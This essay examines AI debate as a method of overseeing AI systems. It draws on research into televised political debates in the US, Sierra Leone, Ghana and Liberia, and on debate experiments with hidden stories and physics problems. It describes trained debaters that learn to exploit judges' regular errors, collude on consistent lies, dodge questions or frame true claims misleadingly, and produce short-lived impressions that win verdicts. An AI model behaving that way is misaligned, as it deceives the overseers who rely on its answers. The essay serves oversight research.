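# What research on political debates implies for AI debate as an oversight method

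## How AI debate works and how its judges differ from voters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the answer that seems right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that studies how to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their overseers.

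For over sixty years, political scientists have studied debates between candidates for office. They have asked whether viewers learn anything, whether viewers only become surer of what they already thought, and whether commentators decide for them who won. All three questions also arise for the judge of an AI debate. But a voter watching two politicians is in quite a different position from a paid judge reading a transcript, and a finding about voters applies to judges only where those differences do not matter.

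### The protocol

In its simplest form the debate runs as follows.

1. Both AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters make short statements in turn, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The verdict becomes a reward for the winner and a penalty for the loser, and training adjusts both debaters so as to win more often.

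Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. A debate follows only one of a very large number of possible lines of argument, so the judge in this example never hears about beaches or summer temperatures. The hope is that strong debaters will pick the line that decides the answer. If they do, a short exchange also provides evidence about the arguments they left out.

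Experimenters have varied most of these steps. In the original proposal, each debater chooses an answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, to test whether the judge can tell the two apart.

The order of speaking varies too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then alternated. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters took simultaneous turns in all three rounds, seeing only the statements from earlier rounds. Simultaneous turns remove any advantage from having the last word. Some protocols also let the judge take part. In the 2023 study, judges could question the debaters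 and decided when to stop.

The fifth step makes AI debate a training method as well as a way of getting advice. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a verdict becomes a number. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) One debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises the solution without proposing another. A smaller AI model then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. The two debaters' rewards add up to 1: if six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The same underlying model plays both roles, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)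 likewise treats debate more as a way of producing reward labels than as an aid to a person with a single question.

Human verdicts are too slow and expensive for training on this scale. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training another model to predict what human judges would decide, and letting it judge most debates. Whether the judge is a human or a model, training can teach the debaters to exploit mistakes that the judge makes regularly.

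### The premise that lies are harder to defend

The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to keep the whole story consistent with every fact the judge can check, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training them to win will also train them to be honest. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

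They did offer a theoretical reason for hope, from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Their argument replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that checks statements. Alone, *H* can settle only questions it can compute quickly, the class P. If an AI system can give it a piece of supporting evidence *x*, *H* can settle any question whose answer is easy to check once found, the class NP. The condition for a "yes" is then ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some *x* convinces the judge on question *q*. If an opponent can answer with any objection *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some *x* survives every possible *y*. Each further turn adds another layer to the condition. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question (polynomially, in technical terms), the judge can settle every problem in the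 class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge cannot count them, but can ask Alice to split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to add up a few totals and test whether that number is prime.

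When the judges are human, the theorem's weak point is its treatment of *H* as an algorithm that always carries out the last check correctly and has no stake in the answer. Irving and colleagues stressed that the theory is an analogy. The first worry they listed was that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, an opponent's sound argument may fail to dislodge it. They thought that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity would limit the method, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

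### The case for involving social scientists

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. Judges who have biases but correct them when someone points them out could end up with better answers than they could reach alone. But a judge with too much confirmation bias could accept misleading evidence for a favoured answer and refuse to hear why it is misleading, and then a thoroughly dishonest debater might be the most likely to win. Which case applies is a question about people that better machine learning does not settle, so the paper appeals to other disciplines, including political science.

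Their proposal was to replace the AI debaters with people, since the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a debate in ordinary language. That reason has lapsed, and most recent experiments use language models as debaters. Several of their conditions for a useful experiment have lasted better:

- The experimenters must know the correct answer, or they cannot tell whether the judge found it.
- The wrong answer must be plausible.
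- The debaters must know more than the judge.
- The judge must be able to check something. Two debaters who have both seen a coin land cannot usefully argue about it before a judge who will never see the coin.
- The debaters must be good at the game. If an honest debater beats a clumsy liar, nobody has learned whether a practised liar would have won.

In one informal trial, two experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a lay judge who had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't realise this, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. In the next trial, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout.

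Irving and Askell saw one large advantage over ordinary social science. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life, and have little control over it. The designers of an AI debate can choose their judges, train them and drop those who do badly. Irving and Askell called this engineering as opposed to science, and hoped for "superjudges" similar to superforecasters, the amateurs whom psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually good at predicting world events. Evidence that untrained people judge badly would therefore not be enough to rule out the method, but the designers would have to find or train better judges, if they could.

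The theoretical paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a problem that remains even if both debaters tell only the truth. The way they frame truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it, so a judge might correctly verify every statement and still accept an interpretation that one debater chose strategically.

### Judge accuracy, consultancy and information asymmetry

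One example illustrates three terms that recur in the experiments. Two debaters have read a short science-fiction story that the judge has not read. One debater argues that the narrator admires a certain character, the other argues that he does not, and only one of them is right.

An *information asymmetry* is the gap between what the debaters have read and what the judge has read. It stands in for the gap in ability that researchers expect between future AI systems and their overseers. Experimenters can't yet supply a debater that outthinks every judge, so they supply one that has seen more. The judge usually gets some of the missing information. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, up to 250 characters in a turn of at most 750. This design is limited because having read a document is only one way of being better informed. Carro,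 Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead had a strong model debate little-known scientific topics in front of people with no expertise in them, without giving the debaters a private document.

*Judge accuracy* is the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer known to be correct. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 percent.

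Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears one AI system instead of two and may question it. The consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is right half of the time, so a judge who always or never believes it will also be right half of the time. To do better, the judge has to notice when the consultant is wrong without an opponent's help. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of the common practice of training AI on human ratings, where a system may learn to sound right to the rater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to accept the reply is in much the same position as the judge.

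If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent helps, but the judges may still do no better than they would with no AI at all. Some researchers, including Khan and colleagues, therefore also record how well judges do when they see only the question and the two answers.

### Informing and reinforcing as measurable outcomes

Writers on political debates often ask whether a debate informs its audience members or merely reinforces their existing views. To compare voters with judges, researchers need to define "informs" and "reinforces" in terms of outcomes they can count, and four outcomes seem to be enough.

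*Knowledge gained* is the increase in the number of factual questions a person answers correctly, such as which candidate supports which tax. *Movement toward a correct answer* is an increase in the probability a person gives to the answer known to be true. *Movement toward one's prior side* is an increase in the probability a person gives to the side they already favoured. *No movement* means that none of these changes occurs. "Informing" should mean either of the first two, and "reinforcing" should mean the third.

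These categories overlap, which makes studies harder to interpret. A viewer who learns both candidates' tax plans and becomes more attached to the candidate she already supported has been both informed and reinforced. When a judge starts out right, moving toward the truth also means moving toward their prior side, so researchers need judges who start out wrong to tell the two apart. For this reason, Carro and colleagues had roughly half of their judges begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic, and recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. They then counted how many judges went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong (a harmful reversal), or stayed where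 they were.

Judge accuracy alone captures little of this. If a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 30 percent before the debate and 45 percent afterward, the judge has moved toward the truth but still picks the wrong answer. Average accuracy also stays the same if ten judges switch from wrong to right and ten others switch from right to wrong.

### When a finding about voters applies to judges

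A finding has external validity if it holds beyond the study that produced it. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide external validity into four dimensions: populations (the people studied), treatments (what they receive), outcomes (what the researcher measures) and contexts (the setting). All four have to match before a finding about one group applies to another.

Findings about voters can apply to AI debate judges despite the differences between the two groups, as long as those differences do not change the effect being studied. For example, if students learn facts from watching a debate, pensioners should too, provided that age and other differences do not affect how much people learn from debates. The direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size, and direction is probably the most we can hope to infer about judges from research on voters.

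| What has to match | Voter watching a candidate debate | Human judge of an AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | Chooses whether to watch; often has a party loyalty | Works for researchers, who may screen or train judges |
| Treatment | Two politicians seeking votes, on many subjects | Two AI systems seeking a verdict, usually on one question |
| Outcome | A vote or an opinion, with no known right answer | A choice between two answers, one known to be right |
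| Setting | Days of commentary and conversation before voting | A verdict straight after the debate |

People choose whether to watch a political debate, and many viewers have settled on a candidate before it starts. Judges in AI debates do not choose which debates they see, and researchers can select the judges. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, trained them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These differences favour AI debate, but less than they might seem to, because party loyalty is only one kind of prior belief. A judge who belongs to no party can still hold strong prior beliefs about vaccines or diet. Other experiments use members of the public with very little screening. When the judge is an AI model, research on voters offers at best a hypothesis to test.

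**Outcome.** There is no answer key for an election. A political scientist can mark a viewer's factual knowledge, but not the vote. Nor does a voter have much to gain from judging a debate well, given that one vote almost never decides the result. A judge's verdict is right or wrong, and researchers can reward accuracy. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked people recruited through the online platform Prolific to name the culprit in a detective story, and added $0.50 to a base payment of $4.50 if they were right. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of performance, but ranked their judges by a score:

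score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who assigned 80 percent to the correct answer loses about 0.3 points, and one who assigned it 1 percent loses about 6.6. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting what they actually believe and stopping once another round is unlikely to add much.

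Paying judges for accuracy should help, and it gives them an advantage over voters, but it requires an answer key. Experiments have one because the experimenters chose questions they could already answer. AI debate is intended for questions that nobody can answer independently; if the answers were available, as Irving and Askell noted, one could train on them directly. On such questions, no one can pay judges for being right or tell them afterwards that they were wrong. Designers might first train judges on questions with known answers, but this assumes that the skill carries over.

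After a candidate debate, viewers hear for days from journalists, campaigns and relatives about who won. A judge in an AI debate normally decides before hearing anyone else's view. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants had to read the turns in order and give their verdict as soon as they had finished. This shuts out commentary, which favours AI debate, but it also removes any benefit of taking time to reflect or checking a claim elsewhere. A voter can look up a doubtful statistic in a newspaper, while many judges have only the two debaters to rely on. Judges who discuss a case with each other before deciding, as some designs allow, are no longer shielded from other people's opinions.

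**Treatment.** An AI debate usually concerns one question, under strict length limits, and its designers can match the two sides exactly by using the same model for both. Politicians range over many subjects, dodge questions, and differ in skill and fame. These differences favor AI debate, but we worry most that training selects AI debaters only for winning. Politicians also want to win, but they have a record to defend and will face the same public again, and a debater in a single AI debate has neither constraint. Arguments can be selected for persuasiveness even without training, as when Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that a stand-in for the judge rated most persuasive.

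Irving and colleagues admitted that training a very capable AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They kept the contest because rewarding both debaters for honesty would require some independent way of recognising honesty, and without one the two could settle on consistent lies. The method therefore depends on the opponent catching a lie and the judge recognising that it has been caught. The closest political equivalent to this training is a campaign testing lines on focus groups, but a focus group hears a few dozen lines, while a debater in training can face the same judge many thousands of times. Research on candidates provides little evidence about persuasion after that much practice, so the evidence has to come from experiments with AI debaters.

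## Learning from a political debate and changing one's vote

A debate between candidates can affect a viewer in three ways. She may learn something, such as that one candidate would raise the minimum wage. She may change her opinion of a candidate's character or competence. And she may change her vote. Evidence for one of these effects is not necessarily evidence for the others, since a viewer can learn a lot about a candidate she would never vote for.

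A judge in an AI debate chooses between two sides, as a voter does, but the choice has a correct answer, like a quiz question about a candidate's position. Research on what viewers learn from political debates and research on whether they change their votes are therefore both relevant to judges. Unfortunately, the findings differ. Viewers often learn from debates, but in established democracies they hardly ever seem to change their votes because of them.

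### What viewers learn

Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, list Benoit, Hansen and Verser (2003) among the works that conclude debates matter. That meta-analysis of research on people who watched American presidential debates found that general-election debates increased viewers' knowledge of the issues and the number of issues they used to evaluate the candidates (issue salience). The debates changed how viewers saw the candidates' personalities, but had no significant effect on how competent the candidates seemed. They could also affect vote preference, and the first debate in a series did so more than later ones.

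These are averages, and the size of most effects varied from study to study. The analysts could not find out why. Results did not clearly differ by whether the viewers were students, how close the election was, or whether researchers compared viewers with non-viewers or with the same viewers' earlier answers.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center tested whether viewers still learned from debates when Hillary Clinton faced Donald Trump in 2016. They questioned viewers before and after the first and third debates (Winneg and Jamieson, 2017, *Learning From the 2016 U.S. General Election Presidential Debates*). According to the Journalist's Resource research digest *US presidential debates* (2020), 5,145 people took part for the first debate and 5,241 for the third, and all of them finished the second questionnaire within 48 hours. The questions covered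 which candidate supported or opposed measures such as the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and which candidate was better qualified. For the third debate, the researchers also asked whether either candidate would threaten the country's well-being.

Viewers' knowledge rose, but their opinions of the candidates barely changed. Before the third debate, 50.3 percent of viewers saw Clinton as a threat and 63.4 percent saw Trump as one. Afterwards, the figures were 50.2 and 63.2 percent.

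It is less clear that viewers learned from the debates themselves. About two thirds of them also followed news coverage of the debate, and the knowledge gain that Winneg and Jamieson highlight is for people who watched that coverage. Those people may have learned from the journalists, or they may have been more attentive to begin with. Facts that the candidates dispute also seem harder to learn. In 2012, according to *All Knowledge Isn’t Created Equal*, viewers learned uncontested facts at a greater rate than contested ones.

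The opinion result has a different weakness. The totals before and after a debate would be nearly identical if nobody changed their mind, but also if about as many viewers turned against Clinton as warmed to her.

### A measure that catches movement in both directions

Le Pennec and Pons designed their study to avoid this problem. They assembled surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017, with 253,000 observations. In each survey, interviewers asked a new group of people every day before the election how they intended to vote. After the election, they asked most of the same people how they had actually voted.

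A respondent counts as consistent if the two answers match, and as inconsistent if they differ or if the respondent was undecided in the first interview. Sixty days before an election, 71 percent of voters are consistent, and one day before it 88 percent are. So at least 17 percent of voters settle on their final choice in the last two months. The figure could be as high as 29 percent if everyone still inconsistent on the last day decides at the last minute.

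Suppose a debate persuades five voters in a hundred to switch from the left-wing candidate to the right-wing one and five others to switch the opposite way, and all ten stick with their new choice. The polls do not move. But these ten people count as inconsistent if interviewed the day before the debate and consistent if interviewed the day after, so consistency rises by ten points. The measure also picks up a debate that leads undecided people on both sides to back their usual party. It misses one kind of reinforcement, in which a voter who already intended to vote for her candidate becomes surer, because she is consistent both before and after the debate.

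Le Pennec and Pons applied this measure to 56 televised debates in 31 elections and seven countries. They compared people interviewed in the three days after a debate with people interviewed on the day of the debate, most of whom had answered before it began in the evening. Because the debates took place at different times, from 44 to 5 days before the vote, the researchers could separate the effect of a debate from the effect of the approaching election.

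After a debate, consistency was on average 0.7 points *lower*, with a standard error of 0.6 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is

−0.7 + 1.96 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5 points

and half a point is about 3 percent of the 17-point rise. So an average debate accounts for at most 3 percent of the movement toward a final choice in the last two months, and three debates in one campaign would account for at most about 1.5 points. The totals tell the same story. Over the same 60 days, the gap between the vote shares that the surveys predict and the final result shrinks by 5 points, and an average debate contributes no more than 0.1 points to this.

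Television ratings, available for 43 of the debates, put the average audience at 22 percent of the population, so most people in these surveys probably did not watch the debate in question. If a debate affected only its viewers, an average effect of half a point would mean an effect of about two points among them, which could decide a close election. Le Pennec and Pons therefore looked separately at people who reported watching debates, although only half of the debates had the necessary data. They found no increase in consistency among these viewers either, or among young voters, voters without a college education or voters with weak party ties. They also found none after first debates or in close races.

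The design estimates what a debate adds to a campaign in which everyone knows the debate will happen, so it does not measure how parties would choose candidates, or how candidates would campaign, if they never had to debate.

Holz, Akin and Jamieson (2016), in *Presidential Debates*, report a survey in which more registered voters named presidential debates as the most helpful source in deciding how to vote than named any other source. But people are not very good at remembering how they decided. In the 45 elections where surveys asked voters when they decided, 48 percent said it was during the campaign, far more than a comparison of their actual answers supports.

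### Trends, and effects that fade

To explain why earlier researchers found effects on votes that they did not, Le Pennec and Pons mainly criticize studies that compare opinion before and after a single debate. Voters converge on their final choice as the election approaches, and consistency rises by about a quarter of a point per day on average. If a researcher interviews one group before a debate and another group a week later, consistency will be about 1.75 points higher in the second group even if the debate had no effect. Other events in the same week may also move opinion, and a researcher with only one debate to study cannot separate their effects from the debate's.

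This criticism does not apply to every earlier study. If experimenters question people immediately before and after showing them a debate, a trend over weeks cannot explain the difference in their answers. Le Pennec and Pons discuss one such experiment, by Fridkin and colleagues (2007), in which people watched the last presidential debate of 2004 live in a laboratory. The experimenters recorded reactions immediately and found large effects on how people evaluated the candidates. Le Pennec and Pons, who found no effects one to three days after a debate, suggest that the effects fade quickly.

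That may well be right, but the laboratory experiment measured opinions of the candidates, while the surveys measured vote intentions. The contrast could therefore reflect the difference between evaluating candidates and choosing one, instead of the passage of two days. To show fading directly, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice, as an experiment in Ghana did.

### Sierra Leone: viewers who knew little beforehand

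The surveys that Le Pennec and Pons used all come from established democracies, where voters hear about the candidates from many sources. In Sierra Leone in 2012, only one voter in four could name a single responsibility of a member of parliament, and fewer than one household in ten had a television. Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2018), in *Debates*, used that year's parliamentary election for an experiment with three levels of random assignment:

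- **Constituencies.** The researchers chose 14 out of 28 constituencies at random to hold a debate, which the civil society organisation Search for Common Ground hosted and filmed.
- **Polling centres.** Within those 14 constituencies, they took 224 polling centres and chose half of them for public screenings in the five weeks before the election. About 19,000 people watched, according to J-PAL's *Debates*, a summary by a research network that specialises in such trials.
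- **Individuals.** In 40 other polling centres, they gave people different parts of the material on a tablet to watch or hear alone.

Voters learned a lot from the screenings. Members of parliament in Sierra Leone receive about $11,000 a year to spend on their constituency. In areas with a screening, 17.4 percent of voters knew the size of this fund, compared with 3.4 percent in areas without one. The share who knew the top spending priority of one major party's candidate was also higher, at 29 percent compared with 14 percent. These figures come from an exit poll held one to five weeks after the screenings, so the knowledge lasted at least that long.

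Votes changed too, though by less. A panel of 25 people from government and civil society watched the recordings and scored each candidate's answers. The candidate whom the panel rated best did 3.5 points better in official returns at polling centres with a screening (standard error 1.6 points). This evidence is weaker than the evidence on knowledge. In the exit poll, the difference was only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. When Bidwell and colleagues applied their strictest adjustment for testing seven hypotheses about voters, the *p*-value for voting for the best debater rose from 0.04 to 0.17, while the *p*-value for knowledge stayed below 0.001. The candidates also responded to the screenings by visiting those communities more often and handing out more gifts, which may have affected votes as well.

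The tablet experiment provides the clearest evidence that people can learn about politics without changing their votes. One group watched the whole debate, another heard a journalist's summary of the candidates' policies and qualifications, and a third saw only a short clip of the candidates chatting about their families and hobbies. The full debate raised an index of political knowledge by 0.135 standard deviations, the summary by 0.111, and the clip by 0.042. The difference between the debate and the summary is small enough to be chance. But only the full debate brought people's policy views closer to those of the candidate they voted for. It also seems to be the only one of the three that moved votes toward the debate's winner, although that estimate is imprecise.

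Bidwell and colleagues conclude that voters need to learn about both policy and personality before they change their behaviour. The summary did not work as well as the debate, so something in the exchange besides the facts made a difference. This is a mixed result for AI debate, because whatever made the difference may not track the truth. It could be the candidates' charm, or viewers may have seen how each candidate's claims held up against the other's.

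The result on policy views is also ambiguous. At polling centres with a screening, the share of voters whose top priority matched that of their chosen candidate rose by 9 points, from 42.5 percent. Some voters may have chosen a candidate who already agreed with them, while others may have kept their candidate and adopted his opinions. The researchers had hoped to separate these two effects but concluded that they could not, because they had not asked the comparison group about its views beforehand. Experiments on AI debate avoid this problem if they record the judge's belief before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did.

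### Ghana: partisans moved, and most of them moved back

Brierley, Kramon and Ofosu (2020), in *The Moderating Effect of Debates on Political Attitudes*, ran an experiment during Ghana's parliamentary election of 2016. They filmed debates in three constituencies and showed them to people on smartphones. Kamur, in *The Moderating Effect of Debates in Ghana*, a policy brief on the experiment, lists the five groups:

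| What people saw or heard | People |
|---|---|
| Candidates' personal background only | 391 |
| Policy discussion only | 409 |
| Both segments, on video | 402 |
| Both segments, sound only | 391 |
| An unrelated video of similar length | 398 |

People who had seen or heard any part of a debate rated all of the candidates somewhat higher. Among supporters of a party, the debates did not improve opinions of their own candidate, but they did improve opinions of the opponent. Partisans became 6 points less likely to say they would vote for their own party's candidate and about 2 points more likely to say they would vote for another party. These shifts were larger for the policy segment than for the personal one. Swing voters showed no detectable change.

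This is the opposite of reinforcement, and it happened among the people with the strongest prior views. It is encouraging for AI debate, since judges who start out on the wrong side most need to change their minds. However, participants were only stating their intentions to an interviewer just after the recording ended. When the researchers questioned a random tenth of them again two days later, the effect had disappeared in the sample as a whole. It persisted among partisans in communities where both parties were competitive, but not where one party dominated. That tenth was about 200 people, spread over five groups and two kinds of community, so it is much less certain where the effect lasted than that it appeared in the first place.

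In Ghana, the sound-only version worked about as well as the video. The audio summary in Sierra Leone taught people without changing their votes, but it was a journalist's report, while people in Ghana heard the candidates themselves. Together, the two experiments suggest that seeing the candidates matters less than hearing them speak. Judges of AI debates usually read a transcript, which contains the debaters' own words but no voices or faces.

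A debate effect that fades is of little use to a campaign, which needs it to last until election day. In AI debate, however, the judge gives a verdict at once, so an impression that would fade within days counts as much as a lasting one. If the verdict serves as a reward in training, the debaters learn to produce such short-lived impressions. Researchers could estimate how often these impressions affect verdicts by asking judges for a second verdict two days later.

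### Is scarce information the explanation?

The obvious way to reconcile these results is that debates change votes where people know little beforehand. Political scientists have long expected debates to matter most when a candidate is unfamiliar, when many voters are undecided and when party loyalties are weak. Bidwell and colleagues give a simple version of the argument in mathematical form. A voter has a prior expectation *β* of how much better one candidate is than the other, and the debate provides a signal *s* of the true difference. Her new estimate is a weighted average of the two:

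new estimate = *δs* + (1 − *δ*)*β*, where *δ* = *σ*<sub>q</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>q</sub>² + *σ*<sub>ε</sub>²)

Here *σ*<sub>q</sub>² is the voter's uncertainty before the debate, and *σ*<sub>ε</sub>² is the noise in the signal. Suppose the noise is 4, the voter expects no difference between the candidates, and the signal from the debate is a difference of 10 in favour of one of them. If her prior uncertainty is also 4, *δ* is 0.5 and her estimate moves to 5. If she already knows the candidates well and her uncertainty is only 1, *δ* is 0.2 and her estimate moves to 2.

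Several results fit this:

- In Ghana, debates improved ratings of minor-party candidates by 11.5 percent and ratings of all candidates together by about 5 percent, according to the International Growth Centre's *The impact of parliamentary debates on Ghana’s 2016 elections*.
- In Sierra Leone, the effect on votes was much larger, at 19 points, where the candidate of the locally weaker party won the debate. Such an upset is more of a surprise to voters. But the standard error was 11 points, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.
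- In American primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party and many are little known, nearly 60 percent of viewers changed their preferred candidate after a debate. The vast majority of viewers of general-election debates did not. These figures are from a review by McKinney and Warner (2013), which The Journalist's Resource summarises.

Other results do not fit so well. If scarcity were the whole explanation, Le Pennec and Pons should have found some effect for first debates, less educated voters or lesser-known candidates, but they found none. The lead candidates in the 2019 European Parliament election were relatively unknown to most citizens, yet *TV debates in EP election campaigns* (2022), which studied their televised debate with surveys in five countries, found basically no effect on which party people chose. (Most viewers could vote only for a national party allied with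 a lead candidate, which may have weakened the link between the debate and the vote.) The theory also does not easily explain why swing voters in Ghana, who had no firm allegiance to protect, did not change their votes.

Primaries also differ from general elections in that voters can change candidates without changing parties. The large shifts in primaries may therefore owe as much to weak loyalty as to voters' lack of information, and the review does not separate the two explanations.

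An experiment in Liberia shows that the effects of debates also depend on who takes part. Bowles and Larreguy (2019), in *Who Debates, Who Wins?*, studied debates in every electoral district before the 2017 election. In randomly chosen districts, the organisers tried harder to persuade the leading candidates to take part. Citizens in those districts learned more about the policies discussed, as the scarcity explanation predicts. But the extra effort helped incumbents, 50 percent of whom won re-election in those districts, compared with 43 percent elsewhere. The incumbents who accepted the invitation tended to be those whose priorities already matched the voters', and challengers were worse at judging whether a debate would help them. Designers of AI debates avoid this problem because they can make both debaters take part.

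Scarcity is therefore probably part of the explanation, though the experiments support it better for learning than for votes. It suggests that a judge who has not read the disputed document and has no opinion about it should change its view a lot in response to a debate, but not necessarily in the right direction. The formula treats the signal as the truth plus random noise, which is as likely to favour one side as the other, whereas a debater who has learned to win will produce errors that all favour its own answer. A judge with a high *δ* is then easy both to inform and to mislead, and has to rely on the opposing debater for protection.

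### What a null effect on votes implies for judges

Even if Le Pennec and Pons are right that televised debates in established democracies change almost no votes, viewers may still be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. A voter may correctly notice that her candidate lost the argument about pensions and vote for him anyway because she cares more about something else. An AI debate has only one question at issue, so a judge who notices that a debater has lost the argument has no such reason to side with that debater.

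Voters also have other sources of information. Le Pennec and Pons think that the media, campaign activists and conversations with friends and relatives account for most changes in vote. One of their explanations is that voters discount what candidates say because they expect it to be biased. If debates add little because voters can get the same information from people they trust more, we can't infer from that small effect how debate would influence the many judges who have no other source.

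Le Pennec and Pons also applied their measure to beliefs about the candidates' qualities and policy positions, using surveys that asked the same questions before and after the election. Some of the questions were about matters of fact, and debates had no significant effect on those answers either. This result is harder to dismiss than the study's others, and it is in some tension with the finding that viewers learn from debates. Both findings could hold if viewers learn facts that the surveys did not ask about, forget what they learned by the second interview, or learn too little for the gains to show up in a sample that includes people who did not watch. Studies of people who choose to watch may also have overstated how much a debate teaches. Random assignment rules out this explanation in Sierra Leone, but not in the United States.

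So the null effect on votes gives little reason to expect that judges will fail, though the evidence on learning gives only moderate reason to expect that they will succeed. The most useful warning for AI debate is that people can learn the relevant facts without using them in their choice. Experimenters cannot detect this by measuring only judges' accuracy. If a judge picks the wrong answer, the honest debater may have failed to get the decisive fact across, which would call for better debaters or longer debates. Or the judge may have understood the fact and given it too little weight, which would call for better judges. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to quiz judges on the contents of the debate as well as ask for a verdict, much as the Annenberg researchers asked viewers about trade policy as well as about Clinton and Trump. Experiments that hide the source document from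 the judge are well suited to this, because whatever the judge knows about the document must have come from the debaters.

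## AI debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

The strongest evidence that debate helps human judges comes from experiments in which the debaters have read a text that the judge has not. Most use a question about a short science-fiction story. The judge resembles the voters in Sierra Leone, who knew little about the candidates beforehand and learned a lot from the debates. But some experiments with stories found no benefit, and comparing them with the ones that did helps show which parts of a debate are useful.

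### How the story experiments work

The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Michael and colleagues used only its hard questions. Most people with 45 seconds to look at the story got these wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

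Without the software that marks exact quotations, a debater could invent a different plot. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only marked quotations. An exact quotation can still mislead, for instance when a debater quotes a character who is lying or stops before the sentence that changes the meaning. The opponent has read the same story and can supply the missing line.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge sees at most about 1.8 percent of an average story per round. In the formula that Bidwell and colleagues used for voters, such a judge has a prior expectation *β* of about zero and a *δ* close to 1, whereas a voter in Sierra Leone could fall back on party loyalty. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses this design for debates between AI models before an AI judge, on the grounds that a judge without the text has to decide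 on the quality of the arguments.

### OpenAI's trials with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried debates about hidden texts in 2019, then settled on harder problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, as they explain in *Writeup*. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Such problems are harder than hidden texts because the judge may lack the concepts needed to follow the argument, such as buoyancy, and not just the facts of a story. The team thought any useful oversight method would have to cope with this.

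The team first had two people exchange statements of up to 350 characters and showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but the workers rushed. The team then switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

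Anyone who has watched politicians debate will recognise the dodging, and the team's response was to change the rules. Under the new rules, each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and so on, until the judge only has to settle a narrow point. A debater can also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from an earlier stage of the debate. The copy does not know which answer would be convenient now, so a debater who keeps changing the meaning of a word gets caught. (With human debaters, the team approximated this by using teams of two.)

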